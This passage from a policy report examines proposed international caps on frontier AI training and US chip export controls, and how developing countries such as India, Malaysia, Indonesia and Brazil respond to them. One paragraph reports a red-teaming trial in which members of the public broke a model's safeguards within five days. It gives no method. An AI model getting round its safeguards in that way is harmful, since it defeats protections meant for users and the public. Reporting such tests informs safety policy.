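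The draft's approval requirement would restrict countries more than its ban. Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and change without permission from a foreign government or company. Under the draft, a country could build such AI only with training runs below 10^22 FLOP, because an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve every larger run. The inspectors could not take data away, but the technical body's staff could examine everything in the training set, which might include health records or government archives.

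The training limit might also have to fall. If research restrictions failed and training methods kept improving threefold each year, in four years a run of about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would produce what a run of 10^24 FLOP produces now. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days without waiting for the Council, and this might interrupt a 39-day run halfway through.

Improvement could be faster than that. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett, who co-wrote the 2025 draft, also points out that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that run models as well as the large ones that train them, which would affect many more countries. The 2025 draft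 could leave the use of existing models largely alone because its drafters judged the models of August 2025 not yet capable enough to be dangerous in this way. Models have improved a great deal since, and the longer states take to agree, the more likely a cap is to restrict countries that only want to run AI.

### Three other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier treaty text, is stricter on the leading companies. It also set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but applied it to owning and using models as well as training them. The United States and China would have had to switch off their best models, so they would not have kept the head start that the 2025 draft leaves them. Everyone else would have lost access to those models too. The treaty also regulated models trained with more than 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in two days.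 Even a hospital that only used such a model would have had to show that it followed safety rules.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of technical and legal controls on chips. It sets no specific limit but mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example. One control, an offline licence, lets a chip perform a set number of operations, then shuts it down or slows it until an authority issues a new licence. An outside authority could therefore stop or slow chips already installed in Nairobi within months by refusing to renew their licences. A first version could work through an update to existing chips, although well-funded states might be able to forge licences.

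Al Ramiah and colleagues would also give chip-making countries production quotas and limit how many chips each buyer could get. They want those purchase limits to reflect development as well as safety and geopolitics, but they suggest no formula. They say Southeast Asian countries could help with inspections, but mention no role for them in setting the limits.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a training limit like the one in the 2025 draft and asks how states should relax it. Finke also assumes that NATO countries and China sign first and pressure other countries. The table compares all four proposals from the position of a country that does not lead in AI.

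| Proposal | Who decides | What the country gives up | What it gets | How the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, plus any states they admit | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100s, some AI research | Normal approval of chip purchases, no dues | By Council decision, with no date |
| Miotti | All member states at yearly conferences, later an agency | Training, owning or using models above 10^24 FLOP | A promise to work in good faith on sharing benefits | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build advanced AI safely |
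| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Possibly a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN | Free purchase of chips and full control over them | Possibly help with the cost of inspections | Not stated |
| Finke | The signatories, advised by a new organisation | Training above the limit | Nothing specific | After five years, unless the signatories agree on conditions or extend it by two |

Developing countries' say in the pause-button council would depend heavily on which body hosts it. The G7 consists of rich countries and the European Union, and the OECD's only members from the developing world are a few Latin American countries. In the UN General Assembly, every developing country could vote. The 2023 treaty is the only one of the four that gives all member states a regular role in reviewing the limit, but it does not specify how they would vote, and the planned agency would later take over the power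 to change the limit.

### How a cap would end

A temporary limit harms a latecomer much less than a permanent one, so the conditions for lifting it matter as much as its level. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades. Before it ended, they would want years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend), broad expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions appear in their explanation but not in the treaty text, so the Council would have no obligation to lift the cap once they were met.

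Finke looked for precedents in eight earlier agreements or families of agreements, including arms-control and environmental ones, but none specified what achievements would end the agreement. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could use the wait to prepare for a burst of training once the cap ended, whether or not the danger had passed. Making the end of the cap depend on an absence of AI accidents would encourage sabotage by anyone who wanted to keep it.

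Direct safety tests would be more accurate but are hard to write. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends capping training immediately and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the signatories could not agree on the proposal, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A known date would help a country such as India to plan. But the countries with most of the world's chips could resume large training runs as soon as the cap ended, while a country that had not built data centres during the cap would start further behind.

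States could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. A newcomer that came close to catching up could therefore cause the leaders to resume the race.

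### Would other states sign?

Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join "once they understand AI risks better" and once they conclude that they need to coordinate. They offer little evidence for this, and the opinions they cite come mainly from AI researchers and the heads of American companies. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data from most countries is sparse. Scher and colleagues also concede that the American and Chinese governments, which have the best view of the technology, were not worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

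A government could also accept the warning but reject the terms. It might want a vote on the limit, a share of the computing power or a date for review before it signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. They do not explain why weaker countries should judge the agreement differently.

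Weaker countries may nevertheless sign. Most have no training project near 10^24 FLOP, so they would give up little in the near term, and membership would help them buy chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that if denying chips to non-members did not work, members could also stop them from renting chips abroad or using models through an API. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, although it allows only five states to keep nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. If many countries signed an AI agreement for these reasons, that would show how much they depend on American and Chinese technology, but it would be poor evidence that they agreed about the risk.

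It would also be weak evidence of whether they would comply. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 10,000 chips, but that groups of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Many governments would struggle to search for them. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that researchers might move to countries that refuse inspections. He writes that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few such countries, but that the whole system would become unworkable if they had enough untracked chips. This gives India and the United Arab Emirates some bargaining power because they could buy chips on a large scale, while Chad has almost none.

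## What developing countries say and do about restrictions

Developing countries have objected to restrictions on AI mostly in statements at the United Nations. When a restriction affected a particular country in 2026, its government usually asked Washington for talks, and several governments offered to help enforce the rule. It is hard to compare what countries say with what they do because critics use "restrictions" to refer to several different grievances.

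### Five complaints about restrictions

The best-known complaint is that restrictions delay development. Hospitals, schools and companies that get a technology later or pay more for it also benefit from it later. A separate complaint is that restrictions create dependence, because a country that cannot buy chips or copy a model has to use someone else's, on terms that the owner or the owner's government can change suddenly.

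Critics also object that the countries a rule binds had no part in writing it, and that a limit favours whoever was ahead when it began. Finally, they complain that the states imposing restrictions offer nothing in return. Each complaint calls for its own remedy:

| Complaint about restrictions | What would answer it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| They delay development | Affordable, reliable access to chips or models | A seat at the negotiations |
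| They create dependence | Chips, model weights and skilled staff under local control | A free subscription to a foreign model |
| The countries they bind had no part in making them | A vote on the rules | Money |
| They favour those already ahead | Limits that reduce the leaders' advantage | An equal limit that lets the leaders keep what they have |
| They come without compensation | Money, technology or computing power in exchange | A promise to cooperate |

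Addressing one complaint can make another worse. If Anthropic gave every Kenyan school free use of its models, pupils would benefit sooner, but the schools would depend more on a company that switched off two models in one evening.

### Four statements by the Group of 77

Between January and July 2026, the G77 made four statements about the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The group made the first three at preparatory meetings and the last at the Dialogue itself, in Geneva.

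This material contains little about restrictions on access. In January, the Group of 77 (2026) did not mention any, but it wanted discussions of AI rules to come with "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", mainly from developed countries.

In April the Group of 77 asked the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build AI and benefit from it. The group did not define the phrase, which at the UN usually refers to economic sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval, such as the American embargo on Cuba. It plausibly covers the chip controls on arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS normally refuses export licences. It less clearly covers the controls on Malaysia or Brazil, for which BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

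The clearest objection came in May, when the Group of 77 warned that measures restricting the flow of technology risk widening the gap in AI between countries and "must be carefully examined". This is a mild complaint about delay. The group named no country or rule, and it asked for the measures to be examined rather than ended.

It was blunter about the other grievances, arguing that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, computing power and technology, and that this could keep developing countries from industrialising. It insisted that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI and called any approach that excludes most of the world's population unacceptable.

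The April statement gives practical examples of exclusion. The G77 asked the organisers not to hold sessions in parallel, because many of its delegations are too small to follow two meetings at once. It also asked what had happened to the travel support for developing countries that the General Assembly had provided for.

The Dialogue opened on 6 July, less than a week after the US government lifted its suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Group of 77 did not mention this, or export controls of any kind. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the Dialogue would succeed if more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships.

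It is unclear why the objection disappeared between May and July. A text for more than 130 states has to suit Iran, which can buy almost no American chips, and also Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which want to keep buying them. General language about development is easier for all of them to accept than criticism of a particular American order.

The G77 has asked for money, but not for compensation in the strict sense of payment for the losses a restriction causes. It wants the money because its members lack electricity, data centres and trained people, and they would lack these even without export controls. In July it called for "voluntary" financing, which no state would be obliged to provide. It also argued that principles such as transparency and human oversight must come with support for the countries that have to apply them, but this support would only help with the cost of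 complying with rules.

In the four statements, the group speaks of development priorities and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies, but never uses the phrase "right to development". A right would imply that some other state has a duty, while policy space mainly requires other states not to interfere.

### The South Centre, the Geneva Dialogue and the New Delhi declaration

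The South Centre, a policy organisation in Geneva set up by developing countries, focused mainly on dependence in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that these countries could come to rely on foreign systems trained on their own national data, and it recommended open-source AI as a way to avoid being tied to one supplier. It also argued that access without the ability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

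The South Centre went further than the G77 on technology transfer, which it wants to be mandatory. It also wants each country to treat its data as a sovereign resource and control how others collect it. Developing countries would then be the ones restricting access. They have few chips, but they do have languages, medical records and government archives that foreign AI companies may want.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This turnout partly addresses the complaint about exclusion, since the UN's scientific panel had cited a count of 118 countries absent from all the major AI talks. But the Dialogue is a place to exchange views and has no power over export controls. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session, records that each government could speak for three minutes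 before the organisers cut off the microphone.

In the same session Secretary-General António Guterres said that most nations had no say in decisions that would shape their futures. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had reached nearly half a trillion dollars in the previous year, while public investment in AI for developing countries was "a rounding error". His proposed Global Fund for AI would hold $3 billion, about 0.6% of that private investment.

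The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four points of emerging agreement in their summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, these were that AI could help development if countries built capacity as well as gaining access; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, especially children's, should be protected; and that governments and companies need to govern AI together. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that participants called for more investment in computing power and institutions.

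India had tried to put similar priorities into a declaration in February, when it hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. By March, 92 countries had signed it. According to a South Centre policy brief, the New Delhi declaration covers seven themes, the first being "democratising AI resources". The declaration stresses open-source systems and respect for national sovereignty, and takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to the basic resources for building AI.

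These themes address delay and dependence, but the South Centre calls the declaration's language aspirational, and several related initiatives are voluntary. A signatory that loses access to chips or models cannot use the declaration to regain it.

### India after the June suspension

Four months after the summit, Indian users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. India had more at stake than most developing countries. It had recently joined Project Glasswing. A week before the loss of access, its largest IT company, Tata Consultancy Services, had announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for the company's staff.

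The Indian government reacted calmly. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports a senior official as saying that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The official expected only temporary disruption for users and thought the lasting damage would be to Anthropic's revenue. India sought renewed access but did not publicly demand a say in how such orders are made. The government was already planning a larger budget for its national AI programme so that Indian companies would rely less on OpenAI and Anthropic.

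Indian cybersecurity companies were more alarmed. Neehar Pathare of 63SATS Cybertech said that without Mythos-class models, firms would go back to older tools and manual checks, and would take weeks rather than hours to repair flaws. The new models had been out for only three days, so he was describing plans that companies had to drop more than services that stopped working. Pankit Desai of Sequretek thought that losing Fable 5 hardly mattered and that losing Mythos 5 was a setback, but that the larger problem was relying on models that other countries can withdraw at any time.

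Advocates of sovereign AI quoted in The Indian Express (2026) saw their case confirmed. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, warned AI users not to confuse access with ownership. Aakrit Vaish, who runs an investment platform, called sovereign AI "the largest business opportunity of our times", which shows that some advocates expect to profit from it.

The investor Mohandas Pai asked the Indian government for 500 billion rupees a year, roughly $5 billion, for AI and other advanced technology, plus loan guarantees worth four times as much. India's existing AI programme has about 104 billion rupees over five years, so Pai's fund would provide about 24 times as much per year.

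Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, opposed spending on that scale. He said that the newest models require huge budgets and restricted chips, and that tens of billions of dollars of public money would have "far better uses". He wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open-weight models, both Indian and Chinese, while companies such as Zoho worked patiently on cheaper methods. This would make India less dependent on American companies without requiring it to match them, but India would rely partly on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights.

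Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the investment firm Lightspeed, thought both of them overestimated the cost. He estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need about $250 million of compute, or $500 million to $600 million with staff, data and failed runs. On that estimate, India could afford to train one and is short of talent and chips rather than money. If Mohapatra is right, export controls matter more for India than for a country that could not pay for the training run anyway. Lightspeed has invested in both Sarvam and Anthropic, so it could gain whether India builds its own models or uses foreign ones.

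Tata Consultancy Services, by contrast, had already chosen to build its products on a foreign model. An application company can often switch suppliers if one model becomes unavailable, as long as another is nearly as good. Such alternatives existed in June, when Anthropic's older models and its competitors' services kept running. Switching offers less protection if the US government applies the same rule to all American models at once.

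### The case for African states to negotiate together

African governments have much less to bargain with than India. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues that they should therefore negotiate as a group, citing US restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad or left foreign markets. The European Union won easier terms for its members first, and African states benefited later from a settlement they had not helped to negotiate.

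Abdillahi considers other ways to reduce the risk and finds each too weak or too slow. African states could require AI companies to run their models in local data centres, but an American order can bind an American company wherever its computers are. Buying from China would add a second foreign dependency. African states could also build their own research and computing capacity, a priority in the African Union's AI strategy, but Abdillahi thinks this could take five to ten years.

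African states could start negotiating at once. Abdillahi wants them to seek a formal part in talks about restoring access after a suspension, through the African Union or a regional body. He sees the continent's free-trade agreement as the best existing framework for this. This is one analyst's proposal, and the African Union has not adopted it. But 54 states have endorsed an African declaration on AI that makes computing power a shared priority, so they would have some common ground.

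The June suspension gives the proposal limited support. EU members already negotiate trade as a bloc and have a far larger market, but the suspension affected them too, and it ended through an understanding between Anthropic and the US government. Abdillahi also notes that open-source encryption and commercial demand helped end the 1990s controls, so European bargaining was only part of the cause.

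Data might give African states something to trade. At the Geneva Dialogue, Mohamed Menfi, the head of Libya's Presidential Council, presented what he called a unified African position. He said that Africans, who have refused to hand over their natural resources, would also refuse to let others exploit their data without a share of the benefit. He complained that Africa has under 2% of the world's data centres, which he attributed partly to a lack of will to share. Withholding data would work only if African governments controlled data that companies want, and much of the data used to train current models is already public.

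### Five governments and the November chip rule

The November rule put more direct pressure on governments because billions of dollars of data-centre investment in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depend on chips that now need an American licence.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia also pledged to tell data-centre operators not to serve companies that the United States had blacklisted. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $30 billion.

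Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules. He also said he had seen no documents proving that tenants of Malaysian data centres had sent chips on to other countries, and that the US government should check buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they were.

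On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A government in this position depends on a foreign state for both the chips and information about its own industry. It cannot easily dispute the American claim that chips are leaking through its territory, or stop them if they are.

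Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them and can help American officials inspect how companies there use their chips. One reason for his confidence, according to the Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, is that only 1% of Nvidia's chips were in use in Singapore, and the government says it knows where they are. Nvidia booked 22% of its revenue from chip sales there, but most of those chips never enter the country.

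Singapore had allowed such an inspection before, in June 2025, when American officials visited Megaspeed, the data-centre company that was the main subject of the smuggling allegations. In May 2026, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand Crackdown*, Thailand's investment board joined the customs department to check all electronics imports and exports, while stressing that the country had to remain neutral between the United States and China. Despite these earlier steps, both countries were on the list in November.

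Cooperation may still help a country later, because BIS considers it when deciding on licences. Jacob Helberg, a senior American official, said in December that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access and that he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. A minister who calls the rule unjust therefore risks slower licences for the country's companies, so polite statements are weak evidence that a government accepts the rule.

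Indonesia complained a little more openly. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that the government respected other countries' decisions, but that Indonesia was a friend of the United States, had always been non-aligned and used its chips lawfully (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). Ten days later she announced three steps: ministries would agree on a common position, data centres would check who their customers are and what they use the computers for, and the government would discuss licences with the United States (Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026)).

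The customer checks would help American officials decide which Indonesian companies to trust. Indonesia's government did not publicly demand anything in return, such as a deadline for licence decisions. The Jakarta Post editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) was blunter, warning that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest it has little influence over. Data centres account for most of an investment category that brought in $10.7 billion between January and September, almost 13% of all investment in the country.

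The editorial also mentions President Donald Trump's threat to put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. The November rule exempts these companies. If Trump carried out the threat, Indonesia could have difficulty attracting them while its own companies waited for licences.

In July, Indonesia's deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, said the country was "nowhere in the global supply chain" because its factories assemble chips from imported parts, even though it has large reserves of useful minerals (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (2026)). He argued that states now compete by creating technological choke points, and proposed that Indonesia produce more of the valuable components itself.

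In late November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped deliveries of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* repeats this report and a warning from Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, that new data centres might be impossible to finish without American approval. Kirida promised to act against anyone who re-exported chips and said that Thailand would talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming".

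Brazil's government played down the rule, saying that the United States was requiring authorisation and had not imposed a ban. It set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effects. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, was more critical, objecting that American subsidiaries in Brazil can receive chips without a licence while their Brazilian competitors cannot. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) reports both positions and attributes Brazil's listing to American concerns about the fast growth of its data centres and the presence of the Chinese company Huawei's cloud business.

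ABES's objection clearly illustrates the complaint that restrictions favour those already ahead, and it comes from companies that compete with the American firms for customers. Even so, ABES recommended negotiation and closer cooperation on export controls. Officials quoted anonymously in Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* did not rule out contesting the rule, but said that it had caused little alarm and that the United States had great influence because it controlled the supply of chips.

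### Brazil's plan for its own computers

Brazil had begun looking for alternatives before November. In August President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announced a programme worth 2.2 billion reais, roughly $400 million, to reduce dependence on American technology. According to Correio Braziliense's *União anuncia pacote de R$ 2,2 bilhões para ampliar soberania digital* (2026), almost half will pay for a public supercomputer, due in late 2027. Most of the rest will go to a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro that Brazil's research network will run with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek. In a longer-term project, Brazilian chips would be designed on RISC-V, an open chip architecture that no company owns.

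The supercomputer's planned speed of 7,200 petaflops matches that of about 7,300 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, it could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in four days, but one of 10^26 FLOP would take about 13 months. The government expects the machine to be among the ten largest in the world for AI, which is very unlikely if the ranking includes private clusters. It would still be large enough for Brazilian researchers to train useful models without renting foreign computers.

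Brazil will choose the supplier by open tender. If the winner offers American chips, it will now need a US licence to deliver them. Chinese hardware would avoid this problem, but Huawei's presence was one of the reasons for putting Brazil on the list. Buying more from Huawei could therefore make it harder for other Brazilian companies to get American chips.

When Brazil signed an agreement with iFlytek in April to develop language models for the public sector, the acting science minister, Luis Fernandes, said that countries without their own capacity would depend on outside technology, and that access to it could be limited (Brasil 247's *Governo firma acordo com China para desenvolver inteligência artificial nacional*). The agreement provides for joint development and knowledge transfer. Brazil will gain more independence if its engineers can maintain and change the systems without iFlytek.

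### China as target, rule-maker and supplier

China presents itself to developing countries as a fellow victim of American restrictions. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*, China's foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry warned of damage to chip supply chains and hinted at retaliation. A month earlier, the commerce ministry had published its own draft controls on AI exports.

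The draft exempts most current uses of Chinese AI in developing countries, so it is the less strict of the two policies. But China has claimed the same power to decide which technology may leave its territory. A government that objects to dependence itself should therefore worry about both countries, though one that objects only to an immediate loss of access has less reason to worry about China.

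China also offers things that developing countries want. In *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Chen (2026) found Beijing courting them with training and infrastructure at a large AI conference in Shanghai in July, while seeking more influence over global AI rules. That month China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the UN Dialogue that countries have a right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). This principle appeals to non-aligned governments and also protects the market for Chinese products.

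The G77's wording also suits China, because the group blames concentration mainly on "the North" and asks developed countries in particular to transfer technology. Excluding the United States, China has more computing power in large AI clusters than all other countries combined, yet the statements it joins contain no specific requests of it.

Developing countries have made different choices between the United States and China as suppliers. El Salvador, which co-chaired the UN Dialogue, has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the AI supply chain. Brazil has brought in two Chinese companies that the United States has blacklisted since 2019. Malaysia runs its national AI programme on a Chinese model and fills its data centres with American chips.

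These differences support Cai and Guan's argument against treating the Global South as one bloc. Brazil's spending also fits their description of the country as seeking technological autonomy. In November the Southeast Asian governments each announced separate talks with the United States, although an Indonesian researcher urged Jakarta to coordinate with its neighbours (CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*).

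Their division of countries into four types covers less well those that earn money by hosting other people's computers. Malaysia and Singapore need chips to keep arriving, whoever owns them, so a rule that favours American cloud companies may do them little harm. The same rule hurts Brazilian firms that want to own data centres. Haiti has neither kind of industry, and the G77's requests for electricity, training and money matter more to it than any chip licence.

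### No stated position on a training cap

Neither the four G77 statements nor the South Centre's statement mentions an international cap on frontier training or any other limit on the size of training runs. Their criticism of export controls does not imply opposition to a cap, because a cap would also bind the United States and China.

A few politicians have seemed reluctant to slow AI down, but they were talking about regulation in general. El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the Geneva Dialogue that the challenge was to build trust in AI and not to slow technological progress. In Shanghai, former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first need a chance to take part in the AI economy. A cap far above anything Mongolia plans to train would leave most of that chance open.

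The five complaints would also apply differently to a cap. All states could negotiate one through the UN, which would answer the complaint about exclusion. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would strengthen that complaint, since only the United States and China would have a guaranteed vote. India might object to a low limit because it wants to train its own large models. Malaysia might worry more that a halt to training would leave its data centres with fewer customers, or it might welcome a system in which registered sites could buy chips without trouble. Their reactions to the November rule do not show which of these concerns would matter most to them.

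## Whether restricted access delays development

The claim that restrictions delay development depends on four premises. Frontier AI would have to raise growth or welfare in poorer countries by more than the models they can already use. The restriction would have to remove access for long enough to matter. The country would have to lack an adequate substitute, such as an open-weight model. And lack of access would have to be what holds the country back, because a better model does little for a clinic without reliable electricity. If any of these premises is false for a country, the restriction does little to delay its development, so the same rule can hurt a software company in Bengaluru without affecting a village in Chad.

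### What frontier AI would add

The United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* argues that even the poorest economies could once grow through specialisation and trade, but that AI now moves the advantage from labour and manufacturing scale to data, digital infrastructure and algorithms. Rich economies already dominate these, so a country that falls behind in AI might lose its route out of poverty.

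This is a forecast about trade, not a measurement, and Malaysia does not fit it well so far. The Straits Times reported that strong demand for AI-related products pushed Malaysia's exports to a record and helped its economy grow 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But Malaysia gained by making these products, and few poor countries have the factories to do that.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the gains to come more slowly. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* reports his view that poorer countries will benefit from "adoption and diffusion", and that racing to build the biggest model is futile for them. He argues that a job is more than a list of tasks, and that the hardest parts to automate lie at the boundaries between tasks. If he is right, a better model raises output only after organisations have changed how they work, which takes years, so getting the model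 a few months late would matter little.

Neither source measures what a frontier model adds to a poor country's income. To judge a restriction, one would need to know how much more the newest model adds than the best one still available. Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of 8 points on its capability index between the best closed and open-weight models, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A Kenyan school limited to the weaker of two such models loses something, but far less than a school with no AI.

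### A model of unequal losses

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) uses a model of two economies, one advanced in AI and one behind, to estimate how political divisions affect countries that lag in AI. Firms in both economies produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and AI capital, which includes chips, data centres and model weights.

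Political tension makes it more expensive to hold foreign assets, so less money crosses the border. The lagging country's currency loses value, so its imported AI capital costs more. Its firms invest less, and because they can borrow only against the capital they own, they soon have to cut hiring too. In the model, firms in the advanced economy can borrow up to 75% of the value of their capital and firms in the lagging one only 50%, so the same shock does more damage in the lagging economy.

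Toledo and Montes-Rojas express the loss as the share of lifetime consumption that people would give up to avoid the tension:

| Tension between the two economies | AI replaces workers: advanced economy | AI replaces workers: lagging economy | AI assists workers: advanced economy | AI assists workers: lagging economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (about today's level) | −0.21% | −1.35% | +0.08% | −0.92% |
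| High | −0.83% | −3.79% | −0.31% | −1.99% |
| Extreme | −1.86% | −6.48% | −0.74% | −3.32% |

A loss of 1.35% is $27 for someone who spends $2,000 a year. The advanced economy can gain a little at moderate tension, because investment in its AI becomes relatively more profitable. In a version with three blocs, a "connector" country on good terms with both sides also gains about 0.5% at moderate tension, because investors send money through it. Toledo and Montes-Rojas use Mexico as their example. Malaysia had a similar role in the chip trade until the American rule of November 2026 made that harder.

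These figures do not measure the effect of a chip ban. The political tension in the model affects all cross-border finance, and when Toledo and Montes-Rojas remove AI capital from the model, 62% of the total loss remains. If the same share applied to the lagging economy, the loss from AI there would be about 0.5% of consumption. The losses are also measured against a world without political tension, which no change in export law could bring about.

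Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It says the cost of holding foreign assets rises almost fourfold between moderate and extreme tension, but its own formula and estimates give a rise of about 3%. It reports that the poorest fifth of households in the advanced economy lose 1.25% and the richest fifth 0.50%, but puts that economy's total loss at 0.21%. The direction of the result is plausible, since countries that import AI capital and borrow on worse terms should lose more when importing and borrowing become harder, but the estimated sizes are much less reliable.

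### Malaysia and the loss of chips

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the November chip rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, according to The Straits Times. CIMB assumed that data-centre operations would be disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction would be postponed. Malaysia's economy is worth roughly $500 billion a year, so the loss would be about $1 billion. Growth has been above 5% and could stay close to that even in this scenario.

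The estimate looks small for an industry that accounts for over a third of the investment Malaysia approved in 2026. This is partly because companies spread approved projects over several years and spend much of the money on imported servers, which do not count towards Malaysia's output.

CIMB's figure covers the data centre business, not the use of AI. Malaysia loses income if a Chinese company stops renting chips in Johor, even if no Malaysian ever used those chips. But an estimate of this kind does not count the harm to a Malaysian hospital that loses a model it uses to help read scans.

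The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is linked to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The share is over 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. Many tenants are unidentified, and if all of them were Chinese, the four-country share would be 63%. Malaysia's central bank governor gave a lower figure of 13% in The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom* (2026), but he was counting companies, which can differ greatly in size. He also said it was too early to know the rule's impact.

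Most analysts expect delays more than a collapse. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, an analyst at Macquarie Capital predicted a "slowdown, not a halt". An analyst at the Malaysian bank RHB expected chip orders for sites already under construction to remain largely intact for 6 to 12 months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). But he made this forecast before Nvidia paused deliveries of AI servers to the region.

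Debt could make the damage worse. Data centres in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans that several banks make together) since 2023, and the region's own banks are the largest known lenders. Natixis cites a calculation that a group of Nvidia B200 chips bought mostly with borrowed money must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. One lost tenant or late licence can therefore make a profitable site lose money. The Business Times reports that a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware has already been frozen. If many operators defaulted, banks might lend less to companies unrelated to AI.

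The effect on Malaysians who want to use AI may be smaller, because they can still rent chips from the American companies that the rule exempts.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

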